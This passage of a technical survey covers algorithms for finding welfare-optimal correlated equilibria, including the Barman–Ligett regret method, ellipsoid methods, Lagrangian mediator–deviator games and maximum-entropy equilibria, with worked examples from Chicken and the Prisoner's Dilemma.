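1. Project the average regret vector $\bar r_{t-1}$ onto the negative orthant, the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. The projection sets the positive coordinates to 0. Subtract it from $\bar r_{t-1}$ to obtain $y$, which keeps the positive coordinates and is 0 elsewhere.
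2. Use $y$ as prices and find a joint action $a^t$ that maximises
$$y_d\,w(a)-\sum_p\sum_j y_p(a_p,j)\bigl[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\bigr],$$
where $y_d$ is the last coordinate of $y$.
3. Update the average: $\bar r_t=\frac{t}{t+1}\bar r_{t-1}+\frac1{t+1}r(a^t)$.

The output is the distribution that gives equal weight to $a^0,\dots,a^N$. The expression in step 2 is the modified welfare, except that welfare now has its own multiplier $y_d$, which rises as average welfare falls further below $w^*$.

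In Chicken with the original payoffs and $w^*=10.5$, the algorithm finds the best CE after four joint actions. The table shows the running totals of three coordinates. The totals for replacing "dare" with "yield" never become positive.

| Joint action | Driver 1, "yield" to "dare" | Driver 2, "yield" to "dare" | Welfare shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (yield, dare), the start | −2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (yield, yield) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
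| (dare, yield) | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| (yield, yield) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first row, only the shortfall is positive, so the algorithm picks the joint action with the highest welfare. After the second row, only driver 2's regret for not daring is positive, so the algorithm picks (dare, yield), where daring would have lowered his payoff by 2. The four plays consist of three distinct joint actions, in proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. No coordinate is then positive, so the run can stop.

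**Theorem.** Let $B=n(n+m-1)$. If the search in step 2 is exact and $N+1\ge B/\varepsilon^2$, the output is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CE with welfare at least $w^*-\varepsilon$.

*Proof.* For a best CE $x^*$, every coordinate of $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim x^*}[r(a)]$ is at most 0. The weights $y$ are nonnegative, so the average of $\langle y,r(a)\rangle$ under $x^*$ is also at most 0, and some joint action has $\langle y,r(a)\rangle\le0$. The modified welfare of step 2 equals $y_dw^*-\langle y,r(a)\rangle$, so its maximiser $a^t$ minimises $\langle y,r(a)\rangle$ and also satisfies the inequality.

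Let $S_t=r(a^0)+\dots+r(a^t)$, and write $S_t^+$ for $S_t$ with its negative coordinates set to 0. Replacing $S_{t-1}$ with $S_{t-1}^+$ can only raise coordinates, so

$$\|S_t^+\|^2\le\|S_{t-1}^++r(a^t)\|^2=\|S_{t-1}^+\|^2+2\langle S_{t-1}^+,r(a^t)\rangle+\|r(a^t)\|^2 .$$

The middle term is at most 0, because $S_{t-1}^+=t\,y$. In the last term, each player has only $m-1$ coordinates that can differ from 0, each between −1 and 1, and the shortfall is at most $n$ in size. The last term is therefore at most $n(m-1)+n^2=B$. Adding up the rounds gives $\|S_N^+\|^2\le(N+1)B$. The average regret vector is $S_N/(N+1)$, so none of its coordinates exceeds $\sqrt{B/(N+1)}\le\varepsilon$. ∎

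Barman and Ligett bound the squared length of $r(a)$ by $2n^2m^4$ and state the number of rounds as $N=O(n^2m^4/\varepsilon^2)$. For 100 players with ten actions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $n^2m^4/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^{12}$, while $B/\varepsilon^2$ is about 109 million. Most of the 109 million comes from the welfare coordinate. If the solver divides that coordinate by $n$, about 9 million rounds are enough, but the welfare guarantee loosens to $w^*-n\varepsilon$, which is within 0.01 per player of the best possible.

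Under the stronger definition, a replacement rule adds up at most $m$ of one player's coordinates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most $\sqrt m$ times the length of the positive part, so $m$ times as many rounds give the stronger guarantee. For any number of rounds, the linear program for new weights can reduce the output to at most $nm(m-1)+1$ joint actions (9,001 in this example) without lowering welfare or raising the error.

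The search does not have to be exact. If every $a^t$ comes within $\beta$ of the highest modified welfare, the middle term in round $t$ is at most $2t\beta$ instead of 0. Adding these up and dividing by $(N+1)^2$ gives

$$\|\bar r_N^+\|^2\le\frac{B}{N+1}+\beta .$$

The solver can therefore tolerate a search error of $\varepsilon^2/2$ if it doubles the number of rounds. The published proof requires a much smaller error, of order $\varepsilon^4/(n^4m^8)$.

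The framework also covers other objectives. To maximise the payoff of the worst-off player, Barman and Ligett replace the welfare coordinate with $n$ coordinates, one per player, each measuring how far that player's payoff falls below the best achievable minimum.

### When the best welfare is unknown

The algorithm uses $w^*$ in the last coordinate, and Barman and Ligett assume that $w^*$ is known. When it is unknown, we can replace it with a guess $v$. If $v\le w^*$, the same proof works because $x^*$ has welfare at least $v$, and the output has welfare at least $v-\varepsilon$.

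If $v>w^*$, the run may still succeed, because an approximate equilibrium can have welfare above $w^*$. The resulting distribution then has the required guarantee. Otherwise, in some round even the best joint action has $\langle y,r(a)\rangle>0$. This is impossible when $v\le w^*$, so it proves that the guess was too high.

It can therefore search by halving, starting with the range from 0 to $n$. At each step it tests the midpoint, then keeps the upper half after a success and the lower half after a failure. The upper end of the range is always at least $w^*$, so once the range is no longer than $\varepsilon$, the last successful guess is at least $w^*-\varepsilon$ and its output has welfare at least $w^*-2\varepsilon$. For 100 players and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this takes 14 guesses. One version of the Lagrangian learning method in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning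 in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) also solves a sequence of games instead of a single one.

### Aggregative games

Maximising modified welfare is NP-hard in general succinct games, so the guarantee is useful only where the structure of the payoffs makes the maximisation easier. Barman and Ligett show that aggregative games have such a structure. In an aggregative game, a player's payoff depends on her own action and on a total to which every player contributes, such as an industry's output. Formally, action $i$ of player $p$ contributes a vector $f_p(i)$ with $k$ entries, the total is $S(a)=\sum_pf_p(a_p)$, and the payoff is $u_p(a)=v_p(a_p,S(a))$. The number $k$ must be a fixed constant.

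Suppose that firms choose quantities, and that the solver has fixed the total at $s$. The profit of a firm that produces $i$ is then known. So is the profit it would make by switching to $j$, because the total would become $s-f_p(i)+f_p(j)$. The contribution of firm $p$ to modified welfare therefore depends only on its own action and on $s$:

$$\tilde v_p(i,s)=y_d\,v_p(i,s)+\sum_jy_p(i,j)\bigl[v_p(i,s)-v_p(j,\,s-f_p(i)+f_p(j))\bigr].$$

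The only remaining link between the firms is that their quantities must add up to $s$. The solver handles this one firm at a time. Let $M(p,s')$ be the highest sum of contributions that the first $p$ firms can reach when their quantities add up to $s'$. Then

$$M(p,s')=\max_i\bigl\{\tilde v_p(i,s)+M(p-1,\,s'-f_p(i))\bigr\},$$

and $M(n,s)$ is the highest modified welfare for the total $s$. The solver repeats this for every possible total and keeps the best result.

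For 100 drivers who choose between two roads, the total is the number of drivers on the first road, which can take 101 values. For each value, the solver fills in a table of 100 drivers by 101 partial totals and compares two actions in each cell. Each search therefore takes about 2 million steps, compared with $2^{100}$ joint actions. The drivers may all have different payoffs.

Contributions that are not whole numbers need rounding to a grid. Barman and Ligett assume that a change in the total changes each payoff by at most the same amount, so a fine enough grid changes modified welfare very little. Rounding is unavoidable because finding the highest welfare exactly in an aggregative game is at least as hard as the NP-hard knapsack problem. Despite this small error, the algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate CE with welfare at least $w^*-\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $n$, $m$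 and $1/\varepsilon$.

The time grows exponentially with $k$. For the 100 drivers and ten roads, the total has to include the number of drivers on each road, and there are about $4.3\times10^{12}$ ways to divide them. In a 2015 summary of this work, Barman and Ligett listed finding other tractable classes as an open problem.

### Ellipsoid methods

The ellipsoid method finds a solution to a system of linear inequalities by enclosing all solutions in an ellipsoid and testing its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, all solutions lie on one side of a hyperplane through the centre, and the method encloses that part of the ellipsoid in a smaller one. After polynomially many steps, either the centre is a solution or the ellipsoid is too small to contain one. Each step needs only one violated inequality, so the method can handle systems with exponentially many inequalities.

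Papadimitriou and Roughgarden apply the ellipsoid method to a system that has no solution. The unknowns are weights $\lambda\ge0$, and for every joint action, the weighted sum of the players' gains from deviating must be at least 1. Given any $\lambda$, let each player $p$ move from action $i$ to action $j$ at rate $\lambda_p(i,j)$, and take the stationary distribution of this process as her mixed strategy. By the balance condition from regret matching, the weighted gains average exactly 0 when all players randomise this way. The average would be at least 1 if every constraint held, so no $\lambda$ satisfies them all.

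They call the procedure "ellipsoid against hope". It ends with a polynomial number of product profiles, one from each step, whose averaged inequalities have no common solution. By linear programming duality, some mixture of these profiles is an exact CE. The solver finds the weights with a small linear program, as it does when reweighting past play, but the profiles come from the ellipsoid method instead of learners. The procedure needs only the expected payoffs of product profiles, which are easy to compute in most succinct games. Its running time grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the number of rounds the learning rules need grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

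In 2010, Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a flaw in the treatment of rounding. They gave a symmetric game with three players and two actions in which the only CE that is a mixture of symmetric product profiles has irrational probabilities, so a computer that works with fractions cannot output it exactly. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) avoids the problem by turning each product profile into a single joint action. They fix the players' actions one by one, choosing each so that the expected priced gain does not rise above 0. This gives an exact CE that uses at most $nm(m-1)+1$ joint actions. Their bound on the number of steps is of order $(nm^2)^6$ times the logarithm of the largest payoff. This is polynomial, but for 100 players with two actions it is about $4\times10^{15}$ before multiplying by the logarithm.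 They add that the bound can be improved.

Neither version controls welfare. To find the best CE, the solver changes the inequalities to $\hat w_\lambda(a)\le t$ for every joint action $a$, and the smallest feasible $t$ is $w^*$. The stationary profile no longer helps. Its priced gains average 0, so its modified welfare equals its ordinary welfare, which may be below $t$ even when some joint action has modified welfare above $t$. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden point out that even when all prices are 0, the solver must determine whether any joint action has welfare above $t$.

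Jiang and Leyton-Brown proved in 2011 that if a solver can find the joint action with the highest modified welfare in polynomial time, the ellipsoid method can find a best CE in polynomial time. The joint actions found during the run are enough to build the equilibrium. The table compares the four methods. The last row uses the round count from the proof above, with an inexact search.

| Method | What the solver computes in each step | Result | Number of steps |
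|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid against hope | Expected payoffs of a product profile | Some exact CE | Polynomial |
| Ellipsoid method with welfare | Highest modified welfare, exactly | CE with welfare $w^*$ | Polynomial |
| Column generation | Highest modified welfare, exactly | CE with welfare $w^*$, and bounds on $w^*$ in every round | Finite |
| Barman–Ligett | Highest modified welfare to within $\varepsilon^2/2$ | $\varepsilon$-approximate CE with welfare at least $w^*-\varepsilon$ | $2n(n+m-1)/\varepsilon^2$ for each guess of $w^*$ |

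Jiang and Leyton-Brown expect column generation to be more practical than the ellipsoid method, although it lacks the polynomial bound.

Exact search is possible in several classes of games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had already found best CEs in anonymous games, where only the number of players who choose each action matters, and in graphical games whose network is close to a tree. Jiang and Leyton-Brown added polymatrix games on trees, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. A player's gain from a deviation is also a sum over her neighbours, so modified welfare has the same tree structure as ordinary welfare. The solver works from the leaves to the root and records, for each action of a player, the highest modified welfare that her branch can reach. It needs only these values from her branch when it moves on to her parent.

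More recent work has extended the first ellipsoid method to richer strategy sets. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact linear correlated equilibria in games played on a tree. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) allows payoffs that are concave, not just linear, in a player's own strategy. These algorithms also return some equilibrium, not necessarily the best one.

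The game with 100 drivers and ten roads is within reach if a CCE is enough and all drivers have the same payoffs. Some optimal set of prices is then also the same for every driver, with one price $\lambda_j$ for the deviation to each road $j$. Let $f_j(c)$ be the payoff of a driver on road $j$ when $c$ drivers use it, and let $c_j$ be the number on road $j$. Jiang and Leyton-Brown show that modified welfare splits into one term per road:

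$$\sum_{j}\Bigl[c_j\,f_j(c_j)\Bigl(1+\sum_{i\ne j}\lambda_i\Bigr)-(n-c_j)\,\lambda_j\,f_j(c_j+1)\Bigr].$$

The solver can add the roads one at a time and keep the best total for each number of drivers placed so far. That takes about 50,000 steps per search, while the method for aggregative games would have to check trillions of totals. For CE in these games, where the weight on a deviation also depends on the road it starts from, they left the complexity open.

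## Welfare proofs with prices on deviations

The solvers in the previous section find prices by solving linear programs or adding up past regrets. Learning rules can also find them. A mediator looks for joint actions with high welfare while an opponent looks for profitable deviations. If both have low regret, the mediator's average play is a nearly optimal approximate equilibrium.

### A game between a mediator and a deviator

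Write $G_p(x,f)$ for player $p$'s expected gain from applying the replacement rule $f$ to her recommendations under the distribution $x$. The best correlated equilibrium (CE) maximises $w(x)$ subject to $G_p(x,f)\le0$ for every player and every rule. Zhang and colleagues move these constraints into the objective and put a single multiplier $\lambda$ on all of them, which gives a Lagrangian:

$$\max_x\ \min_{\lambda\ge0,\;f_1,\dots,f_n}\Bigl\{w(x)-\lambda\sum_p G_p(x,f_p)\Bigr\}.$$

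The replacement rules may be random. If $f_p$ replaces $i$ with $j$ with probability $f_p(j\,|\,i)$, then $\lambda f_p(j\,|\,i)$ is the price of that replacement, and the expression in braces is the expected modified welfare.

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is a zero-sum game, which two people could play as follows.

1. A fair coin decides whether there is a deviator. If there is, chance picks the player $p$ whom the deviator will represent. The mediator sees neither outcome.
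2. The mediator picks a joint action $a$.
3. The deviator, if there is one, sees $p$ and the recommendation $a_p$, and picks a replacement $a'_p$.
4. The mediator receives $-2\lambda n\,u_p(a'_p,a_{-p})$ if there is a deviator and $2(1+\lambda)\,w(a)$ if there is not. The deviator's payoff is the opposite.

Averaging over the coin and the choice of player gives exactly the expression in braces.

In Chicken, the best CE is optimal for the mediator only if the multiplier $\lambda$ is at least 0.75, the shadow price of each binding constraint at that CE. If $\lambda=0.5$, the mediator's best strategy is to always recommend (yield, yield), which has modified welfare $12-2\cdot0.5=11$, although either driver would gain by daring alone. Above 0.75, the mediator's only optimal strategy is the best CE. Zhang and colleagues prove that every game has a critical multiplier $\lambda^*$ above which the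 mediator's optimal strategies are exactly the best equilibria.

### No-regret play of the game

**Theorem.** Fix $\lambda$ and suppose that after $T$ rounds the regrets of the two sides sum to $R$. Let $\bar x$ be the average of the mediator's distributions, and let $D(\bar x)=\sum_p\max_f G_p(\bar x,f)$ be the players' total gain from their best deviations. Then

$$w(\bar x)\ge w^*-\frac RT\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\bar x)\le\frac1\lambda\Bigl(w_{\max}-w^*+\frac RT\Bigr).$$

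*Proof.* In a zero-sum game, the regrets sum to $T$ times the two sides' combined gain from best replies to the average strategies. The mediator's best reply earns at least $w^*$, because the best CE has that welfare and no deviation gains anything against it. The deviator's best reply to $\bar x$ holds the mediator to $w(\bar x)-\lambda D(\bar x)$. Therefore

$$w^*-w(\bar x)+\lambda D(\bar x)\le\frac RT.$$

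Obeying is one of the allowed rules, so $D(\bar x)\ge0$, and dropping that term gives the first claim. Using $w(\bar x)\le w_{\max}$ gives the second. ∎

Each player's gain is at most $D(\bar x)$, so $\bar x$ is a $D(\bar x)$-approximate CE. The second bound stays above $(w_{\max}-w^*)/\lambda$ for every $T$, so this argument guarantees a small equilibrium error only when $\lambda$ is large. A solver that knew $\lambda^*$ could instead use a fixed $\lambda>\lambda^*$. At the critical multiplier $\lambda^*$ the game has value $w^*$, so every distribution satisfies $w(x)\le w^*+\lambda^*D(x)$. Combining this with the last inequality of the proof gives $D(\bar x)\le R/\bigl(T(\lambda-\lambda^*)\bigr)$, which vanishes as $T$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed.

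### Large multipliers and a threshold game

The deviator cannot learn $\lambda$ along with the replacement rules. If $\bar x$ leaves any player a profitable deviation, a larger $\lambda$ would always have been better in hindsight, so the deviator's regret has no upper bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix $\lambda$ in advance as a function of $T$. Payoffs in the game grow in proportion to $\lambda$, so ordinary learning rules give regrets of order $\lambda\sqrt T$. The welfare error is then of order $\lambda/\sqrt T$ and the equilibrium error of order $1/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=T^{1/4}$ makes both of order $T^{-1/4}$.

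Optimistic rules, which use the last round's payoffs to forecast the next round's, keep the sum of the regrets to order $\lambda$. The solver can then set $\lambda=\sqrt T$, and both errors fall as $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100 million.

With optimistic gradient steps, the mediator's last-round strategy also converges to the best equilibria, at rate $T^{-1/4}$. Independent learners cannot match this in general, because their play in a single round is not correlated, as the mediator's strategy can be, and so could only be an approximate Nash equilibrium.

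The critical multiplier can be very large. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, a player who defects against a cooperator might earn 0.601 while the cooperator earns 0.199. Defecting then always earns a player 0.001 more than cooperating, so the only CE is (defect, defect), with welfare 0.4. The modified welfare of (cooperate, cooperate) is $1.2-0.002\lambda$, which stays above 0.4 until $\lambda$ reaches 400. With $\lambda=10$, the mediator would always recommend cooperation, which is a 0.001-approximate CE with three times the welfare of the exact one.

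A solver that insists on the exact optimum must solve this game very precisely, to an accuracy of order $\varepsilon/\lambda^*$. Methods that train neural networks by trial and error rarely reach such accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives the opponent one unit of weight to divide between a welfare target $v$ and the players' constraints:

$$\max_x\ \min_{q,\;f_1,\dots,f_n}\Bigl\{q_0\bigl(w(x)-v\bigr)-\sum_pq_p\,G_p(x,f_p)\Bigr\},\qquad q_0+q_1+\dots+q_n=1,\quad q\ge0 .$$

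If the objective and the players' payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs of this game lie between −2 and 2, whatever the critical multiplier is. Its value is 0 if some CE reaches the target and negative if none does. In Chicken, with the original payoffs and $v=11$, the opponent can put weight 0.4 on the target and 0.3 on each driver's deviation from yielding to daring. The mediator gets $0.4\cdot1-0.6=-0.2$ from (yield, yield), $0.4\cdot(-2)+0.3\cdot2=-0.2$ from (yield, dare), and $-4.4$ from a crash. These payoffs are all negative, so no CE of Chicken has welfare 11.

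The solver halves the range of possible targets after each game, as the Barman–Ligett algorithm does with its guesses of $w^*$. It solves about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ games, each to accuracy $\varepsilon$, and finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium whose objective is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best.

Both versions are mainly for games played on a tree. Each round takes polynomial time if the players also report their observations to the mediator, because the mediator then remembers everything it has learned. In a game given by a payoff table, the mediator chooses among $m^n$ joint actions, so the running time is exponential in the number of players.

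### Prices that adjust by gradient steps

A solver can also start every price at 0 and raise it only as far as the deviations require. In round $t$ the mediator picks the joint action $a^t$ with the highest modified welfare. Let $g^t_p(i,j)$ be player $p$'s gain from replacing $i$ with $j$ at $a^t$, or 0 if she was not told to play $i$. Each price then takes a gradient step:

$$\lambda_p(i,j)\leftarrow\max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda_p(i,j)+\eta\,g^t_p(i,j)\bigr\}.$$

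The final prices bound the equilibrium error. Each price rises by at least $\eta g^t_p(i,j)$ per round, so the average gain from a replacement is at most its final price divided by $\eta T$.

The modified welfare of $a^t$ is at least $w^*$, so $w(a^t)\ge w^*+\langle\lambda^t,g^t\rangle$. Zinkevich's argument, applied to the prices' distance from 0, shows that the products $\langle\lambda^t,g^t\rangle$ sum to at least $-\tfrac\eta2\sum_t\|g^t\|^2$. Average welfare is therefore at least $w^*-\tfrac\eta2\max_t\|g^t\|^2$.

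In Chicken with $\eta=0.05$, the mediator recommends (yield, yield) for about 15 rounds, until both drivers' prices for daring approach 0.75. It then switches among the three crash-free cells, and the prices stay near 0.75. They cannot exceed 1.05, because (yield, yield) stops being the best choice once either price passes 1. After 1,000 rounds, no replacement raises a driver's average payoff by more than 0.021, and average welfare is at least 10.4.

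Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, use a similar update for mean field games, which are the limits of symmetric games as the number of players grows to infinity. Each player responds only to the distribution of the whole population. In the paper's games, each player controls a quantity that also fluctuates randomly over time, and incurs costs that depend on the population. A mediator randomly draws a path for the population and recommends strategies that would produce it. Players must decide whether to follow the recommendation before the draw, so the equilibria are coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). Such a game can have infinitely many CCEs alongside a single Nash solution, so the choice among them matters.

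Let $\rho$ be the mediator's distribution over population paths, $C(\rho)$ the cost that the mediator wants to minimise, and $E(\rho)$ the most that a player could save by committing to one strategy of her own. Then $\rho$ is a CCE exactly when $E(\rho)\le0$. Over $N$ rounds, the algorithm alternates two updates:

$$\rho^{k+1}=\arg\min_\rho\bigl\{C(\rho)+\lambda^kE(\rho)+\tfrac12B(\rho,\rho^k)\bigr\},\qquad \lambda^{k+1}=\max\Bigl\{0,\ \lambda^k+\frac{E(\rho^{k+1})}{\sqrt N}\Bigr\}.$$

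$B$ is a Bregman divergence, which keeps the mediator's distribution from jumping between extremes as it does in the Chicken run. Let $\bar\rho$ and $\bar\lambda$ be the averages over the rounds and $K$ the largest possible value of $E(\rho)^2$. Campi and colleagues prove that for every $\rho$ and every $\lambda\ge0$,

$$\bigl[C(\bar\rho)+\lambda E(\bar\rho)\bigr]-\bigl[C(\rho)+\bar\lambda E(\rho)\bigr]\le\frac{(\lambda-\lambda^0)^2+B(\rho,\rho^0)+K}{2\sqrt N}.$$

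Setting $\rho$ to the best CCE and $\lambda=0$ bounds the mediator's excess cost, and setting $\lambda$ to one more than the optimal price bounds the players' regret $E(\bar\rho)$, so both errors are of order $1/\sqrt N$. Campi and colleagues instead state the regret bound with $\lambda=1$, which adds a term for how far the cost of $\bar\rho$ falls below that of the best exact equilibrium. In welfare terms, this corresponds to an approximate equilibrium with welfare above $w^*$.

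The theorem needs a CCE in which every player would do strictly worse by committing to any fixed strategy. In Chicken, the even mixture of (yield, dare) and (dare, yield) qualifies, since each driver expects 4.5 and no fixed action earns more than 4. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has no such CCE, because in its only CCE a player who commits to defecting does exactly as well as one who goes along. The strict loss from deviating limits how high the price can go. In finite games the linear program guarantees such a limit, but here nothing guarantees one without the strict loss. The theorem also assumes that each $\rho$ has a single best deviation and that the population affects the players' costs but not how their states move.

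### Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium

Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, use prices on deviations for a different objective. They choose the CE with the highest entropy $H(x)=\sum_ax(a)\ln\bigl(1/x(a)\bigr)$, which measures how unpredictable the joint action is. For each player, no other CE with the same distribution over the others' actions makes her action harder to predict from theirs.

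Put a price $\lambda_p(i,j)$ on each incentive constraint and maximise entropy minus the priced gains. Setting the derivative with respect to each $x(a)$ to zero gives

$$x_\lambda(a)=\frac1{Z(\lambda)}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_p\sum_{j}\lambda_p(a_p,j)\bigl[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A joint action is less likely if players would gain by leaving it. The formula has only $nm(m-1)$ parameters, and the right prices are those that minimise $\ln Z(\lambda)$.

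To find them, split each gain into its positive and negative parts under the current distribution. Let $R^+$ be the expected gain from replacing $i$ with $j$, counting only the joint actions where the replacement helps, and $R^-$ the expected loss where it hurts. The difference $R^+-R^-$ is the player's regret, and it is also the slope of $-\ln Z$ in the direction of that price. Ortiz and colleagues give two updates of the form $\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\lambda+\delta\}$:

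$$\delta=\frac1{2c}\ln\frac{R^+}{R^-}\ \text{ (logarithmic gradient)},\qquad \delta=\frac1{2c}\cdot\frac{R^+-R^-}{R^++R^-}\ \text{ (gradient ascent)}.$$

The constant $c$ must be at least the sum of the absolute gains from all deviations at any joint action. Since the exponential function is convex, a change of $\delta$ in each price satisfies

$$\frac{Z(\lambda+\delta)}{Z(\lambda)}\le1+\frac1c\sum\Bigl[(e^{-c\delta}-1)R^++(e^{c\delta}-1)R^-\Bigr],$$

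where the sum runs over all players and replacements, each with its own $\delta$, $R^+$ and $R^-$. The logarithmic rule minimises the right side, and each term becomes $-(\sqrt{R^+}-\sqrt{R^-})^2/c$. So $\ln Z$ keeps falling until every positive price has $R^+=R^-$ and every zero price has $R^+\le R^-$, which are the conditions for the maximum-entropy CE.

In Chicken, only the constraints against replacing "dare" with "yield" bind, and their price is $\tfrac15\ln2\approx0.139$. With $c=4$, each round of the logarithmic rule multiplies the distance to this price by 3/8, while gradient ascent multiplies it by about 11/16 near convergence. The resulting CE puts probability 0.258 on (yield, yield), 0.297 on each cell where one driver dares, and 0.148 on a crash. Its welfare is 8.44, lower than in any Nash equilibrium, because its high entropy spreads probability over all joint actions, including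 bad ones.

Ortiz and colleagues also describe the updates as a negotiation. Each player keeps her payoffs and prices private and proposes a distribution over joint actions. An arbiter multiplies the proposals together, normalises the result and sends it back, and each player raises the price of any replacement she still regrets not making.

The formula gives every joint action positive probability, so it cannot represent a CE in games where every CE gives some joint action probability zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the prices would have to be infinite. Allowing a small error $\varepsilon$ in each constraint solves this problem. The sum in $Z(\lambda)$ has $m^n$ terms, but it can be computed efficiently in graphical games whose network is close to a tree, and random sampling can approximate it in other games.

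### Adding welfare to the entropy

The same derivation works for the objective $w(x)+\tau H(x)$, where the temperature $\tau>0$ sets how much entropy counts. The optimal distribution over CEs then has the form

$$x_\tau(a)\ \propto\ \exp\bigl(\hat w_\lambda(a)/\tau\bigr),$$

with the modified welfare $\hat w_\lambda$ in the exponent. The prices minimise $\tau\ln\sum_a\exp(\hat w_\lambda(a)/\tau)$, a smoothed version of the highest modified welfare that column generation uses as an upper bound on $w^*$.

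The loss of welfare is at most the temperature times the logarithm of the number of joint actions. If $x^*$ is a best CE, then

$$w(x_\tau)+\tau H(x_\tau)\ \ge\ w(x^*)+\tau H(x^*)\ \ge\ w^* .$$

The entropy of a distribution over $m^n$ joint actions is at most $n\ln m$, so $w(x_\tau)\ge w^*-\tau n\ln m$. The welfare loss per player is therefore at most $\tau\ln m$, regardless of the number of players. With ten actions per player, a temperature of $\tau=0.004$ keeps this loss below 0.01.

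In Chicken the number of joint actions is 4, and the actual loss is much smaller than the bound.

| Temperature | (yield, yield) | One driver dares | Crash | Welfare | Guaranteed welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 10.50 | 9.11 |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.502 | 0.041 | 10.00 | 3.57 |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.532 | 0.108 | 9.10 | none |
| Entropy only | 0.258 | 0.593 | 0.148 | 8.44 | none |

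Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Coupled Optimization Framework for Correlated Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, give a closed form that needs no search for prices. Each player $p$ chooses a non-negative weight $\alpha_p(a)$ for every joint action, and the product of the players' weights is the probability of $a$. Each player maximises her expected payoff plus an entropy bonus scaled by $1/\kappa_p$. At the solution $\ln\alpha_p(a)$ equals $\kappa_pu_p(a)$ plus a constant, so the joint distribution is

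$$x(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl(\sum_p\kappa_p\,u_p(a)\Bigr).$$

If every $\kappa_p$ equals $1/\tau$, this is the formula for $x_\tau$ with all the deviation prices set to 0.

Li and colleagues bound player $p$'s gain from a replacement by the largest value of $\ln\bigl(\alpha_p(a)/\alpha_p(b)\bigr)$ over pairs of joint actions, divided by $\kappa_p$. With the closed form substituted, this bound becomes the largest value of $u_p(a)-u_p(b)$, which is the full range of the player's payoffs, so every distribution satisfies it for any $\kappa_p$. In Chicken with $\kappa_p=1$, the formula puts probability 0.91 on (yield, yield). Welfare is 11.73, but each driver gains 0.82 by daring when told to yield, and this gain approaches 1 as $\kappa_p$ grows. The closed form is quick to compute, but without prices it need not be close to an equilibrium.

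### How much error to allow

In Chicken, an allowed error of $\varepsilon$ raises the best welfare by up to $1.5\varepsilon$. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the increase is four times as large.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The only CCE is (defect, defect), with welfare 0.4. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin to decide which player cooperates while the other defects. Each player expects 0.5 and would get 0.6 by always defecting. This distribution is therefore an $\varepsilon$-CCE with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and its welfare is 1.0.

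The exploitability–welfare frontier $W(\varepsilon)$ is the highest welfare of any $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE. In this game, a player who commits to defecting gains 0.4 where both would have cooperated and 0.2 where she alone would have. The mediator does best by using up the allowed error first on the two cells with one cooperator and only then on mutual cooperation, which gives

$$W(\varepsilon)=\begin{cases}0.4+6\varepsilon, & 0\le\varepsilon\le0.1,\\ 1+\tfrac23(\varepsilon-0.1), & 0.1\le\varepsilon\le0.4,\\ 1.2, & \varepsilon\ge0.4.\end{cases}$$

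The first slope, 6, is the sum of the two players' prices, which are 3 each. In every game, the frontier is nondecreasing, concave and piecewise linear in $\varepsilon$. It is concave because an even mixture of an $\varepsilon_1$-approximate and an $\varepsilon_2$-approximate CCE has an error of at most the average of the two. With payoffs between 0 and 1, every distribution is a 1-approximate CCE, so $W(1)=w_{\max}$ and concavity gives $W(\varepsilon)\ge\varepsilon\,w_{\max}$. The initial slope can be arbitrarily large, and in the earlier game with a temptation of 0.001 it is 800.

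Whether an error of 0.1 is acceptable depends partly on when the players can deviate. A player who decides before the coin toss gives up 0.1 out of a possible 0.6 by following the mediator. If she decides after hearing "cooperate", she knows that the other will defect, so by following the mediator she gives up 0.2 and gets nothing. The average loss is 0.1 because she hears "cooperate" half the time. A mediator can therefore count on the extra welfare only if deviating has a drawback that the payoffs omit, such as effort, or if the players don't know their payoffs precisely.

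To compute the frontier, *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* treats all the players together as one more potential deviator. If they could deviate jointly, they would move to the joint action with the highest welfare and gain $(w_{\max}-w(x))/n$ each on average. For a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the solver minimises

$$\max\Bigl\{\theta\cdot\max_{p,j}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim x}\bigl[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\bigr],\quad (1-\theta)\,\frac{w_{\max}-w(x)}{n}\Bigr\}.$$

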